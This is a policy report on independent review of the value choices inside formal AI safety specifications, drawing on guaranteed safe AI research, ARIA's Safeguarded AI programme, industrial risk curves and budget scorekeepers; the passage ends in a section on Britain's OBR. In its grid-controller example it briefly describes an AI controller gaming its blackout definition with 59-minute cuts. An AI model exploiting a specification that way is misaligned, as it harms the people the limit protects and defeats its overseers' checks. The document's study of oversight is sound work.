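# Independent expert review of the value choices in formal AI specifications

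## Which value choices does a formal AI specification contain?

A formal AI specification is a mathematical statement of which effects of an AI system are acceptable. Engineers already write such statements for robots, medical devices and other machines whose failures can injure people. Some AI researchers want them for powerful AI systems too, because a computer can check a system against a mathematical statement even in situations that no tester would think to try. Whoever writes the specification has to decide how much risk is acceptable and whose harm counts, yet few of the people who will live with that risk can read it. One possible remedy is independent expert review, in which a body separate from the writer examines the specification and reports on it, roughly as budget offices examine the cost of bills and scientific panels examine evidence for ministers.

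### How guaranteed safe AI works

The designs that depend most on such specifications are called guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines them by three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. Given the world model, the verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it does.

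The verifier needs a world model because harm usually happens outside the computer. Without one, it can check only how outputs relate to inputs, for instance that a controller never orders a generator to exceed its rated power. To check that nobody gets hurt, it also needs a description of each order's effects.

The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system meets the specification for every possible input. A weaker one is an upper limit on the probability of a violation, and a still weaker one is an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing time. All of these go further than the usual practice of hiring people to provoke bad behaviour before release. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways round its precautions within a day.

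Each of these guarantees holds relative to the world model and the specification. If the model misdescribes the world, the proof is still correct about the model. Engineers can look for such errors by taking measurements and monitoring the running system. They cannot fully check a specification this way, because it contains value choices, which are choices in a specification or model that evidence alone cannot settle.

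### Four choices in a power-grid controller

An AI controller for a power grid can serve as an example. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the thesis of a British research programme, describes a neural network in this role as a system whose stability may be too hard to prove by conventional means. The controller has to match supply to demand from moment to moment. When supply falls short, it can start reserve plants, drain batteries, or disconnect some districts so that the rest keep their power.

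The author of a specification for this controller might use probabilistic temporal logic, a notation for statements about how likely events are over time, and write:

P≤0.0001 [ F≤8760 blackout ]

In words, the probability of a blackout within the next 8,760 hours (one year) must be at most one in 10,000. (All figures in the grid example are invented.) This line contains at least three value choices, although most of the work of checking it is engineering. If the specification also deals with who loses power, it contains a fourth.

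The specification must define "blackout", and that definition determines which harms count. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate, meaning that in borderline cases people disagree about whether anyone was harmed. Suppose a blackout is defined as any loss of supply that lasts an hour or more. A 50-minute cut then doesn't count, though it could kill a patient whose home ventilator has a flat battery. Higher bills and smoke from reserve diesel plants don't count either. A controller that searches hard for ways to meet the definition may even drift towards 59-minute cuts. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people or machines aim at it. Which harms can count also depends on what the world model includes. If the modellers left out home ventilators, the specification has no term for protecting the people who depend on them.

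Evidence helps more in setting the probability limit. Engineers can estimate how much reserve capacity it would take to go from one blackout in 1,000 years to one in 10,000, and how much that would add to bills, but they can't estimate whether households ought to pay for the improvement. A limit may also need a baseline. Ammann describes specifications that cap the probability of a harmful outcome relative to a world in which the system does nothing. On a grid, "nothing" could mean that no one adjusts the generators, which would soon cause a blackout and make almost any controller look good by comparison. It could also mean that today's human operators stay in charge, which would be a far harder test.

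The time horizon is also a value choice. A specification that covers only one day would let a controller run transformers hot, which can improve that day's performance but cause failures years later. A longer horizon, however, lowers the confidence that a proof can support. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that the controller meets its specification over n steps supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that it will do so in reality. If the controller acts every five minutes and ε is one in a million, this figure is about 99.97% for a day, 90% for a year and 35% for ten years. They suggest that operators could deploy a system for a limited period and verify it again at the end. This is sensible engineering, but daily checks will not catch slow damage to the transformers unless the specification covers it. A manufacturer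 that wants an impressive number has a reason to prefer a short horizon, even though people who will still be on the grid in ten years have a reason to prefer a long one.

The last choice is how to weigh harms to different people. Suppose a specification for a region of 100,000 households caps expected outages at 200,000 household-hours a year. One controller rotates the cuts, so that every household loses two hours. Another cuts off only a valley of 2,000 households, each of which loses 90 hours, for a total of 180,000. Both controllers meet the specification, and the second scores better. A rule that no household may lose more than ten hours would exclude the second controller. A rule that gives extra weight to homes with medical equipment might also exclude it, depending on who lives in the valley. A specification that limits only the total contains a value choice even if its author never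 considered the valley, because it counts every lost hour equally, regardless of who loses it or how many hours they have already lost.

An AI system could learn people's values from data instead of having an author write them down, but somebody would still have to decide whose judgements go into the data. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the idea and are cautious about it. Most sources of data fit many different sets of preferences equally well, even in unlimited quantity, and a person usually can't inspect the learned result. For the valley, learned values could be worse than a written sum, which its residents could at least find and object to.

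### Why a correct proof leaves the choices alone

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes a scheme in which a policy's author or the system's operator first writes down a condition that every action must meet. A compiler turns the condition into an algebraic relation that equals zero exactly when the action complies. The AI agent then attaches a short cryptographic proof to each action, and whoever receives the action can check the proof without trusting the agent or looking inside it. All the mathematics comes after the condition is written, so if the controller that starves the valley sent a certificate with each switching order, every certificate would be valid. Gabbay accepts that a certificate does not show that anyone chose the policy wisely, and that governance is needed because mathematics, logic and cryptography cannot close this gap alone.

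*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that generative models write, defend and test, finds the same limit in testing. When the specification itself permits the harm, no check of the finished product can detect the fault, and only the owner of the requirement can judge it. The paper therefore calls for a person or organisation to own the specification, answer for the system over its whole life and have the power to stop it. It assigns the underlying requirement to "whoever the system is for". That is clear enough for a company's internal software, but for a power grid it could mean either the firm that buys the controller or the households the grid supplies, who would write different specifications.

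*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies on agents that run on large language models, states most bluntly that writing a specification is a form of power, because the author determines which behaviours the system may show. It warns that a specification based on corporate policy may protect the business at the expense of its users, and that one based on regulations may lag behind the technology. It also warns of a "completeness illusion", in which a certificate leads people to expect more safety than the specification covers. The review makes this argument in a few paragraphs of an appendix and offers no data. The grid case nevertheless suggests that the argument is right, because it follows from what a proof is.

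The figures in the same review concern translation errors, which are a separate problem. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning, a result that Dantas and colleagues rate as very uncertain. A specification's author would want to know about such errors. But the author may have intended the sum that sacrificed the valley, in which case better translation would not help the people who live there.

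Formal specifications still have a real advantage for the public. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that they make democratic oversight easier, because outsiders and regulators can audit and debate a concrete specification. In other safety-critical industries, they note, a developer has to set out the assumptions behind its safety case, and the regulator or society at large can challenge them. An AI system that learned its caution in training also takes some level of risk on other people's behalf, but nobody has written that level down. A critic of the grid controller can point to 0.0001 and demand 0.00001. Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI, the specification should encode society's risk criteria, ideally as the outcome of collective deliberation, but the definition does not specify who would deliberate or how the outcome would become a formula.

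### ARIA's attempt to settle acceptable risk

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, set out to fill that gap. It runs a £59 million programme on guaranteed safe AI, called Safeguarded AI. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 paper. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals dated 15 October 2024, offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams from economics, law and the social and political sciences, for up to 18 months. ARIA labelled the work TA1.4, or sociotechnical integration.

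In the call, ARIA asked for tools that representative groups could use to deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable risk. It also asked for bargaining rules for cases where people's goals and tolerance of risk are irreconcilable. On the grid, the valley and the city would first try to agree on how to share the cuts, and if they failed, a formula would combine their positions. ARIA also wanted ways to elicit societal risk curves, which show how often a society will accept accidents of a given size. It hoped that some of the work would produce algorithms that engineers could build directly into a specification. By April 2025, ARIA was funding six teams, according to its *Safeguarded AI* web page. It planned a further £1 million for a second phase on the effects of such systems on society, with a call expected around late 2026.

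The programme changed course in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that commercial AI models had improved faster than he expected, so a specialised team to develop machine learning for the programme no longer seemed worth its cost. ARIA stopped selecting that team and decided to widen the mathematical toolkit instead. The interview does not cover the deliberation research. Ammann, who was programme director by May 2026, then wrote the second thesis. It moves the £18 million meant for machine learning into tools, makes cybersecurity the first application, and drops the earlier focus on international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper.

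TA1.4 remains in the thesis as a set of questions. Ammann acknowledges that specifications reflect choices about acceptable risk and about trade-offs between competing preferences. She wants them to be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". But the call for this work is closed, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page of June 2026 lists it as archived. The part of the programme it belongs to has no money left to allocate. The thesis doesn't mention the second phase or anything the six teams found. ARIA planned to choose the teams in February 2025, so even the longest projects should finish around the second half of 2026.

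It would be too strong to say that ARIA has abandoned the work, but it has proposed no procedure that someone writing a specification could adopt today, and its new priorities postpone the hard cases. A specification for a secure firewall rarely creates a conflict between districts. The question of who decides will return with energy grids, which remain on the list of later applications.

### Accountability, review bodies and capture

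Deliberation, if it works, gives the public a say before the author starts to write, while accountability concerns what the author owes the public afterwards. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave the standard definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which is the person or body the actor must answer to, such as a parliament, a court or a regulator. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

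For the grid, the actor is the company or agency that wrote the specification, and the forum might be the energy regulator or a committee of parliament. The author would have to explain why the limit is one in 10,000 and why the specification adds up household-hours regardless of who loses them. The forum would have to be able to question those explanations and, if the answers were poor, withhold a licence or order a new specification. Publishing the formula on a website meets none of these conditions by itself, because the author still has not explained the choices and does not have to answer to anyone.

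The questioning is the weak point, because a committee that cannot follow the specification will not know to ask about the valley. The formula above takes one line, but the definition of a blackout and the world model beneath it could run to thousands. Better AI tools do not remove the need to read them. Ammann expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and their assumptions, which people must audit carefully. She hopes for software that helps them by bringing up edge cases and hidden assumptions, but someone with no stake in the answer still has to use it.

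That someone could be a review body, an expert organisation that examines a specification or model, is separate from its author, and reports to others. This report considers later whether such a body would be a forum in Bovens's sense or only an aid to one. In either role, its usefulness depends on its freedom from capture, the steering of its work towards the interests of those it reviews or those who appoint or fund it.

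The industry under review can capture the reviewers. The maker of the grid controller holds the data they need, may pay their fees and may later employ them, so the reviewers have reasons to approve a one-day horizon. The government that appoints the reviewers can also capture them. A minister who wants cheap electricity before an election may prefer a loose limit and may replace an expert who objects to it. Reducing one risk can increase the other, because reviewers who are funded by the state instead of the manufacturer become dependent on the minister.

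A family in the valley will know that its power was off for 90 hours, but not be able to tell from the specification whether the controller failed or did what its author allowed. Someone may have to read the specification for the family, which would then have to rely on a reading it cannot check.

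## What could an outside body check in a specification?

A body that reviews the grid specification for the family in the valley could do any of four jobs: check the proof, check that the running controller conforms to the specification, test the world model against evidence, or review the specification's value choices. With each successive job, the findings depend more on values, and more people have grounds to dispute them. A body that has only checked the proof can truthfully say it has reviewed the controller's safety, so the family needs to know which job it did.

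### Checking the proof and the running system

To check a proof, a reviewer needs the specification, the world model, the description of the controller that the verifier worked from, and the proof itself in a form that another program can read. Finding a proof may take enormous computing power, but checking one is usually far easier because the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. The result is close to a yes or no. Either the proof holds, or a specific step doesn't follow, or the proof relies on an extra assumption, such as that no two power lines ever fail at once. A manufacturer that disagrees can ask somebody else to run a different checker. ARIA wanted its research teams to publish their code openly so that many parties could verify for themselves that an AI system complies with agreed norms.

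Weaker guarantees give reviewers slightly more to dispute. Suppose the verifier has no proof and simulates the grid instead. If n simulated years pass without a disaster, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that the yearly frequency is below roughly 3/n, so a claim of "at most four in a million" requires 750,000 simulated years without one. A reviewer can check this arithmetic, but somebody also had to choose the 95% confidence level, and at 99% the same claim would require about 1.15 million years.

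A conformance check takes the specification as fixed and tests whether the system meets it. A proof covers only a description of the controller, and the company may have since updated the software or installed it on a grid with different sensors. The reviewer therefore needs access to the running system and its logs, and preferably measurements that the operator didn't make. The reviewer might find that the verified version is not the one in use, or that the controller cut off a district for 64 minutes and recorded no blackout, although the specification counts any loss of an hour or more. The operator could reply that most of the households had power again after 58 minutes. Better meters or clearer drafting would settle that dispute without anyone having to decide whether an hour is the right threshold.

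Engineers call this kind of work verification. The *2026 Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), distinguishes it from validation, which tests whether the specification meets the needs of the user, the developer or society.

### Testing the world model

For this job the reviewer needs the model, the data behind it and, ideally, data not used to build it, such as another region's records of storms and equipment failures. A finding compares prediction with observation. For example, the model might predict two transformer failures in a very cold week, when the last ten such weeks averaged five. Other engineers can object that the records are old or that new transformers behave differently, but more evidence would in principle settle the disagreement.

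Evidence is thinnest for the worst accidents because they are rare, so modellers have to decide how cautious to be. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes its conventions for this in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). HSE says its staff do not take an absence of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk. When they assess toxic substances, they add safety factors that depend on the quality of the data and the severity of the effect. They also test how much the result changes when they vary the assumptions that fill gaps in knowledge. These practices are sensible, but the data can't determine how large a safety factor is worth its cost.

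HSE also calculates risks for a hypothetical person. For chemicals at work, this is often someone in good health who works exactly 40 hours a week. This saves HSE from assessing every worker separately, and it prevents employers from making a dangerous job look safe by replacing the staff every few weeks. But if a grid model were built around a hypothetical healthy household, it would leave out people on home ventilators, and comparing its predictions with average outage records would not reveal the omission. A reviewer therefore has to check whom the model represents as well as whether its predictions are accurate.

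British regulators once had separate committees consider the evidence and the trade-offs when setting limits on workers' exposure to hazardous substances. The first, WATCH, considered the science. It recommended a limit if it judged that exposure at that level posed minimal risk to health and that employers could reasonably keep to it. For many substances that can cause cancer or asthma, it could not identify a safe level. In those cases a second committee, ACTS, weighed the risk to health against the cost and effort of reducing exposure. The Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw the system, consulted the public before approving either kind of limit.

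The handover came where the evidence could no longer settle the question, which seems the right place. But WATCH chose the uncertainty factors for the substances it kept, and both committees included representatives of employers and employees alongside scientists. HSE drew a similar line in its later work on chemical sites. It consulted on proposals for revised policies, then asked a small group of specialists to advise on the estimation problems respondents had raised (HSE, *Societal Risk*).

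### Reviewing the value choices

A specification review examines whether the specification is the right one. The reviewer needs to see the alternatives that the author considered, the reasons for rejecting them, and who would be better or worse off under each. For the valley, the reviewer needs to see how many hours each district would lose under several candidate rules and how much each rule would add to bills. Findings are usually conditional, for example that the controller is acceptable if an hour lost in the valley counts the same as an hour lost in the city, however many hours the valley has already lost.

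Disputing the calculation takes expertise, but anyone who lives on the grid can dispute the "if" without any mathematics. Bengio and colleagues call human disagreement over how AI systems should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", but note that institutions such as voting give people an acceptable way to resolve it in practice. They also warn of "pluralism washing", in which technical methods for balancing viewpoints distract from who holds power. A review body that surveyed 1,000 households and averaged their answers into a formula could be accused of this if the manufacturer had written the questions.

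Expert bodies outside AI have reviewed official rules on risk in this way. In *Risk is more than just a number* (1996), the Health Council of the Netherlands followed up its earlier comments on the Dutch government's approach to environmental risk and set out its reservations in an annex.

### One limit on deaths, two curves

A risk curve plots F(N), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, against N, so engineers can compare frequent small accidents with rare large ones. ARIA hoped to adapt these "societal risk curves" from fields such as nuclear energy and aviation to high-stakes AI. A grid specification could include a limit line on the same graph and require the controller's F(N) to stay below it for every N.

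HSE's 2001 document offers a starting point for such a line. HSE first published tolerable levels of risk on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who led a public inquiry into a nuclear power station, and its inspectors still use the 2001 approach. HSE proposes treating the risk from a major industrial activity as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. Politics shaped this figure as much as engineering did. It comes from studies of the industrial installations on Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed these installations, and ministers judged their risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, so anyone who uses it for a power grid has made a choice that a reviewer should point out.

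The criterion fixes one point, and HSE does not say how steeply a line through that point should fall. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an online engineering textbook, gives the usual form of the line:

F(N) ≤ C / N^α

The constant C sets the height of the line and the exponent α its steepness. If α is 1, accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare. If α is 2, they must be a hundred times as rare. Two lines that both pass through HSE's point give these yearly limits:

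| Deaths (N or more) | F = 0.01/N | F = 0.5/N² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 |

Suppose blackouts that kill 1,000 or more people, perhaps in a long winter freeze, have a proven frequency of four in a million a year under the grid controller. With exponent 1, the limit is ten in a million, and the controller passes. With exponent 2, the limit is half of one in a million, and the controller fails because the proven frequency is eight times the limit. The proof, the software and the world model are the same in both cases.

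A reviewer can calculate the exponent α at which the verdict changes. For a line through HSE's point, the limit at 1,000 deaths is 1/5,000 divided by 20^α, which equals four in a million when α is about 1.3. The controller passes if α is lower than this and fails if it is higher.

The reviewer can also say who gains and who loses from exponent 2. It gives more protection to city residents, hundreds of whom could die in a single long blackout, and less to people in a small valley, where a blackout might kill ten, because its limit at ten deaths is five times laxer. The average number of deaths a year is the sum of F(N) over all N. A controller that ran right up to the limit at every size up to 1,000 deaths would cause about 7.5 deaths a century on average with exponent 1 and about 82 with exponent 2, most of them in small accidents.

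That result is odd for a rule that TU Delft calls "risk averse". Both lines pass through the same point at 50 deaths, so the steeper one is higher below that point and allows more frequent accidents there. If the author had made them meet at one death instead, exponent 2 would have been stricter at every larger size. The Dutch line for industrial installations, F = 0.001/N², also has exponent 2 but is far lower throughout. At 50 deaths it allows one accident in 2.5 million years, which is 500 times stricter than HSE's figure, although the Dutch line was a reference for local decisions and HSE's marks what is intolerable. A reviewer who reported only the exponent would miss these differences in strictness.

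### What expertise can say about the exponent

In his doctoral thesis on Dutch policy for industrial accidents and floods, *How safe is safe enough?*, Jongejan (2008) reports that such lines typically have exponents between 1 and 2. The Netherlands used 2 for chemical plants and for the transport of dangerous goods. TU Delft attributes this to public aversion to mass deaths, because people may regard the loss of 1,000 lives in one explosion as worse than 1,000 separate deaths on the roads. Jongejan also argues that large accidents damage a community's ability to function, socially and economically. But he cites decision researchers who think the number of deaths is too crude a measure of an accident's harm to society.

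Exponent 1, which TU Delft calls "risk neutral", fits the view that a death counts the same however many others die with it. When Jongejan wrote, the Dutch government applied this view to flood defences, where its cost-benefit analyses valued deaths in proportion to their number, but its rules for chemical plants gave extra weight to large accidents. A reviewer could report the mismatch but would need further argument to call it a mistake. Jongejan thinks that limits on large accidents should vary with the cost of reducing risk.

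Experts can settle part of the dispute. If large accidents damage communities in ways that small ones don't, researchers can try to measure that damage, and the results would help determine how steep the line should be. But they cannot measure whether the public's dread of mass death should count once the damage is accounted for. Jongejan says bluntly that no scientist has superior knowledge of which risks should be acceptable to everyone. An engineer's training gives her opinion on that question no more weight than the opinion of someone in the valley.

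Experts can, however, find faults in the form of the rule that no choice of exponent would fix. In Jongejan's example, a decision maker finds a plant just acceptable when each year it has a 1% probability of an accident that kills ten people and a 0.01% probability of one that kills 100. A limit drawn through these figures caps the probability of ten or more deaths at 1.01%. If engineers then eliminate the larger accident, a decision maker who counts every death equally should accept a 1.1% probability of the smaller one, since the expected number of deaths would be the same, but the limit stays at 1.01%. The limit would match the decision maker's judgement only if 100 deaths were no worse than ten.

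Another fault is applying the limit to the wrong unit. The Dutch limit for transporting dangerous goods applied to each kilometre of a route. In Jongejan's example, a 25-kilometre route that just meets the limit on every kilometre passes. A route that exceeds it fivefold on one kilometre and is very safe on the other 24 fails, although its total risk is lower. A company with ten regional grid controllers could exploit the same weakness. Each controller might just meet the limit while the ten together caused disasters ten times as often as the limit allows for one.

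The curve also doesn't show who dies. F(N) would look the same whether every fatal blackout struck the valley or the blackouts struck at random. Dutch rules therefore combined the line with a limit on the risk at each location, which TU Delft gives as one in a million a year for homes and schools. A reviewer of the grid specification could recommend a similar cap, but that would go beyond reporting what the specification contains.

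### Disclosure, recommendation and verdict

A review body can limit itself to disclosing alternatives. For the grid, it would report that the controller passes up to an exponent of about 1.3, list the groups that gain and lose on either side of that value, and leave the choice to others. Jongejan favours this approach for cost-benefit analysis. When people disagree about how to value something, he would show them how the result changes with the valuation and leave the weighing to politics. But the body still decides which alternatives to show. If it compared exponents 1 and 2 and never mentioned a cap for each district, the valley's residents would lose under both options and might not learn that a third existed.

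A recommendation tells the decision maker which alternative to choose. HSE makes recommendations to planning authorities when someone wants to build near a chemical plant. It advises against most new housing where a hypothetical resident's yearly risk of death would exceed ten in a million, raises no safety objection below one in a million, and looks more closely at cases in between. It is stricter about new homes than existing ones, reasoning that refusing permission costs relatively little while making an existing site safer can cost a great deal. Because HSE states this reasoning, a council that disagrees with it can see why it might also reject the advice.

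A binding verdict overrides the author's decision, for instance by keeping the controller off the grid. This causes little difficulty when the verdict rejects a broken proof, since any competent checker should reach the same result. But if a review body refuses a licence because it prefers exponent 2, it has made the value choice itself, and the public has to hold the reviewers to account as well as the author.

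Numerical limits are often less binding than they look. HSE describes its limits on the risk of death as guidelines for use with common sense. In HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which concerns major hazard sites, the policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, meaning risks that matter because many people could die at once. Operators should take cheap measures voluntarily. The maximum exposure limits for cancer-causing substances did bind employers, but only after the Health and Safety Commission had approved them.

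The Dutch line worked differently again, because local authorities could approve a plant that exceeded it. They had to justify doing so, and they also had to justify accepting a risk below the line. The number could therefore lead to an explanation without determining the decision, which is close to what Bovens asks of an actor who must account for one.

The Netherlands stopped requiring the curve on 1 January 2024, when new rules took effect (Staatscourant, 2025). Authorities must still consider the chance that ten or more people will die (*Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, a Dutch guide to the change). They may still calculate the curve, but must set their own policy on what the old guide value means (Provincie Zuid-Holland, *Beleidsregels externe veiligheid conform de Omgevingswet*).

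*Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, 2020) reports that the change was made because an evaluation found that the curve did not match how administrators and citizens perceive risk. If local politicians struggled with a line that takes two numbers to define, they would probably do worse with the specification of an AI controller, so disclosure alone may not be enough.

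The government replaced the curve with maps of the areas around a plant where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. A councillor can see at a glance whether a proposed school lies inside one. But the boundary depends on which accidents the mapmakers leave out as too unlikely. In 2020 they ignored accidents with a yearly chance below one in a billion, and officials were still discussing whether to raise that cutoff to one in a hundred million, which could shrink some of the areas. The councillor could not tell from the map alone that anyone had chosen a cutoff.

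## How do budget scorekeepers work, and have they stayed independent?

A legislator voting on a tax bill sees a figure for its cost but, much like the Dutch councillor with the hazard map, can't tell from it which conventions produced it. The figure usually comes from a scorekeeper, an official, non-partisan office that estimates what budgets and bills will cost. Scorekeepers are a useful precedent for the review of AI specifications because they have spent decades presenting results to politicians who can't check them and often dislike them. However, scorekeepers mostly work with conventions set by others.

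### From a bill to a number

The US Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974 to have an alternative to figures from the president's budget office. As CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) explains, the office works for congressional committees, publishes its estimates and makes no policy recommendations.

CBO has little legal protection. Under the U.S. Code's *Establishment* section, the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate (by custom the majority party's longest-serving senator) appoint the director for a four-year term. They consider recommendations from the two budget committees and must choose based on fitness for the job, without regard to party. A director may stay on after the term ends until they appoint a successor. Either chamber can remove the director by passing a resolution, and the law does not require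 a reason.

An estimate starts from a baseline, CBO's projection of spending, revenue and debt over the next ten years if current laws generally stay in place. Analysts then work out how much the bill would change those amounts. They take the text as written, whatever its sponsors intend, and allow for changes in behaviour, such as more people claiming a benefit if the bill raises it. In a conventional estimate, they assume that the bill doesn't change the size of the economy. When Congress asks, CBO also does a dynamic analysis, which includes the bill's effect on the economy and the resulting change in tax revenue. For income and payroll taxes, CBO must by law use estimates from the Joint Committee on Taxation, a separate congressional body.

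CBO typically aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. This is a value choice, although it sounds neutral, because it treats an estimate that is too low as no worse than one that is too high by the same amount. By contrast, HSE uses safety factors for toxic substances because it would rather overestimate a danger than miss one.

The law requires the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves. CBO produced 975 estimates in 2025, according to *The Congressional Budget Office’s Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2027* (Swagel, 2026). Phillip Swagel, an economist, has been CBO's director since 2019.

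CBO's estimates are advisory, and Congress has to do very little with them. Some budget rules depend on costs, and a member who thinks a bill breaks one can raise a point of order, a formal objection that can block the bill. But the budget committees decide which estimate counts, and CBO reserves the word "scorekeepers" for them. A 2010 pay-as-you-go law requires automatic spending cuts when new laws add to deficits. The White House budget office keeps the tally of those laws' effects, generally using its own estimates, and Congress can cancel the cuts. In a question printed in CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026), Representative Andrew Clyde complained that Congress often erases the tally, which he compared to shredding a credit card bill.

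### Loans that earn money or lose it

The federal government lends to students, farmers and home buyers, and guarantees many private loans. CBO's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* projects that the loans and guarantees issued that year will save the government $15.3 billion over their lifetime under the method in the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, but cost it $51.9 billion at fair value, an estimate of what the market would charge to take on the same obligations.

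An invented loan programme shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the government lends $1,000 million and expects to get $1,040 million back in a year, after allowing for defaults. Under the 1990 law, scorekeepers discount this repayment at the interest rate on Treasury debt. At 3%, the repayment is worth about $1,010 million today, so the programme seems to earn $10 million. Private lenders would want a higher return, because borrowers tend to default together in recessions, when losses hurt most. If they demanded 6%, the same repayment, with the same expected defaults, would be worth about $981 million, and the programme would cost about $19 million.

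The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Credit Programs* reports the argument for fair value, that costs should reflect market risk. Opponents reply that the government borrows at the Treasury rate and never pays out the extra charge for risk in cash. Economists can estimate how much investors dislike risk, but evidence alone can't settle whether a loan programme for poor students should carry a charge for that dislike. The answer affects which programmes look like bargains when Congress decides what to cut.

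According to the National Taxpayers Union's *Government Accounting Rules Hide Tens of Billions in Risk to Taxpayers*, CBO considers fair value the more comprehensive measure. The budget still uses the 1990 method because Congress wrote it into law, so CBO can only print its preferred figure beside the official one. Brady's *CBO Reforms Would Increase Effectiveness, Aid Lawmakers*, testimony for a group that campaigns for lower taxes, supports a bill that would make fair value the official standard. If the bill passed, the official cost of the same loans would rise even though borrowers were no less likely to repay.

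### One tax law, two baselines

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which made his 2017 tax cuts permanent. Congress passed it as a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the 60 votes usually required to end debate. Much of the 2017 law was due to expire at the end of 2025, so the new law's estimated cost depended on whether the baseline included that expiration.

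CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Public Law 119-21* (2025) measured the law against current law, under which the cuts would have ended, and found that it adds $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. That figure excludes interest and any effect on the economy, as American Action Forum's *A Closer Look at CBO’s Score of the One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) points out. The other estimate used a "current policy" baseline, which assumed that the cuts would have continued anyway. Against that baseline, the law reduces deficits by $366 billion. The Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* reports both estimates, which differ by about $3.8 trillion.

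| What CBO costed | Under the convention with official force | Under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Federal loans issued in 2027 | Saves $15.3 billion (1990 law) | Costs $51.9 billion (fair value) |
| The 2025 tax law, over ten years | Saves $366 billion (current policy, used in the Senate) | Costs $3.4 trillion (current law) |

In its notes to the Senate estimate, CBO (2025) attributes the current-policy baseline to a budget resolution that let the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee adjust the baseline for current tax policy, so CBO did not choose it. The Joint Committee on Taxation then estimated the cost of extending 26 provisions of the 2017 law, and CBO measured the bill against the resulting baseline. Senate rules bar a reconciliation bill from adding to deficits after the period the budget covers. Measured against current law, permanent tax cuts would plainly add to those deficits.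 Because the adjusted baseline already included the cuts, extending them was scored as costing nothing, and the Senate could make them permanent by a simple majority.

The chairman's side had a better argument than the word "gimmick" suggests. CBO's usual baseline doesn't strictly follow current law either, so a Republican senator could fairly ask why it extends expiring spending programmes but not an expiring tax cut. A 1985 act requires CBO to assume that most spending programmes above $50 million a year will continue after they expire. In the January 2025 baseline, this rule added $1.1 trillion over ten years for food aid alone. CBO must also assume that Social Security will keep paying full pensions after its trust fund runs out, which CBO projected would happen in 2033. CBO calculates that such assumptions together accounted for $3.1 trillion of projected deficits between 2026 and 2035.

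The timing weakens this argument. When Congress passed the cuts in 2017, the expiry dates held down their official cost. In 2025 the Senate's baseline ignored the same dates, so neither law's enforcement score included the cost of the later years. A senator who wanted taxes and spending treated alike could have proposed a rule for all future bills, before anyone knew whom it would favour. A grid specification's author could switch baselines in a similar way by comparing the controller with human operators in one test and with an unattended grid in the next.

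While the Senate was considering its version of the bill, Senator Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the budget committee, asked CBO for an estimate measured against current law. CBO responded with *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025), which gave both estimates and identified the chairman's adjustments. Outsiders could also convert the current-policy score to a current-law one, as the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a watchdog group, did in *CBO Score Shows Senate OBBBA Adds Over $3.9 Trillion to Debt*. The figure in the title includes interest. CBO could not stop the chairman from choosing a baseline, but it disclosed his choice before the vote.

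### British targets and Dutch manifestos

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has more influence than CBO over the official forecast and less freedom to discuss policy. The chancellor George Osborne set it up in 2010, arguing that ministers shouldn't be able to bend forecasts to fit their budgets, and Parliament gave it a legal basis in 2011. The OBR writes the forecast the government uses. Departments draft costings for individual measures, and the OBR questions these costings and decides whether to endorse them. It then judges whether the government is more likely than not to meet its fiscal targets.

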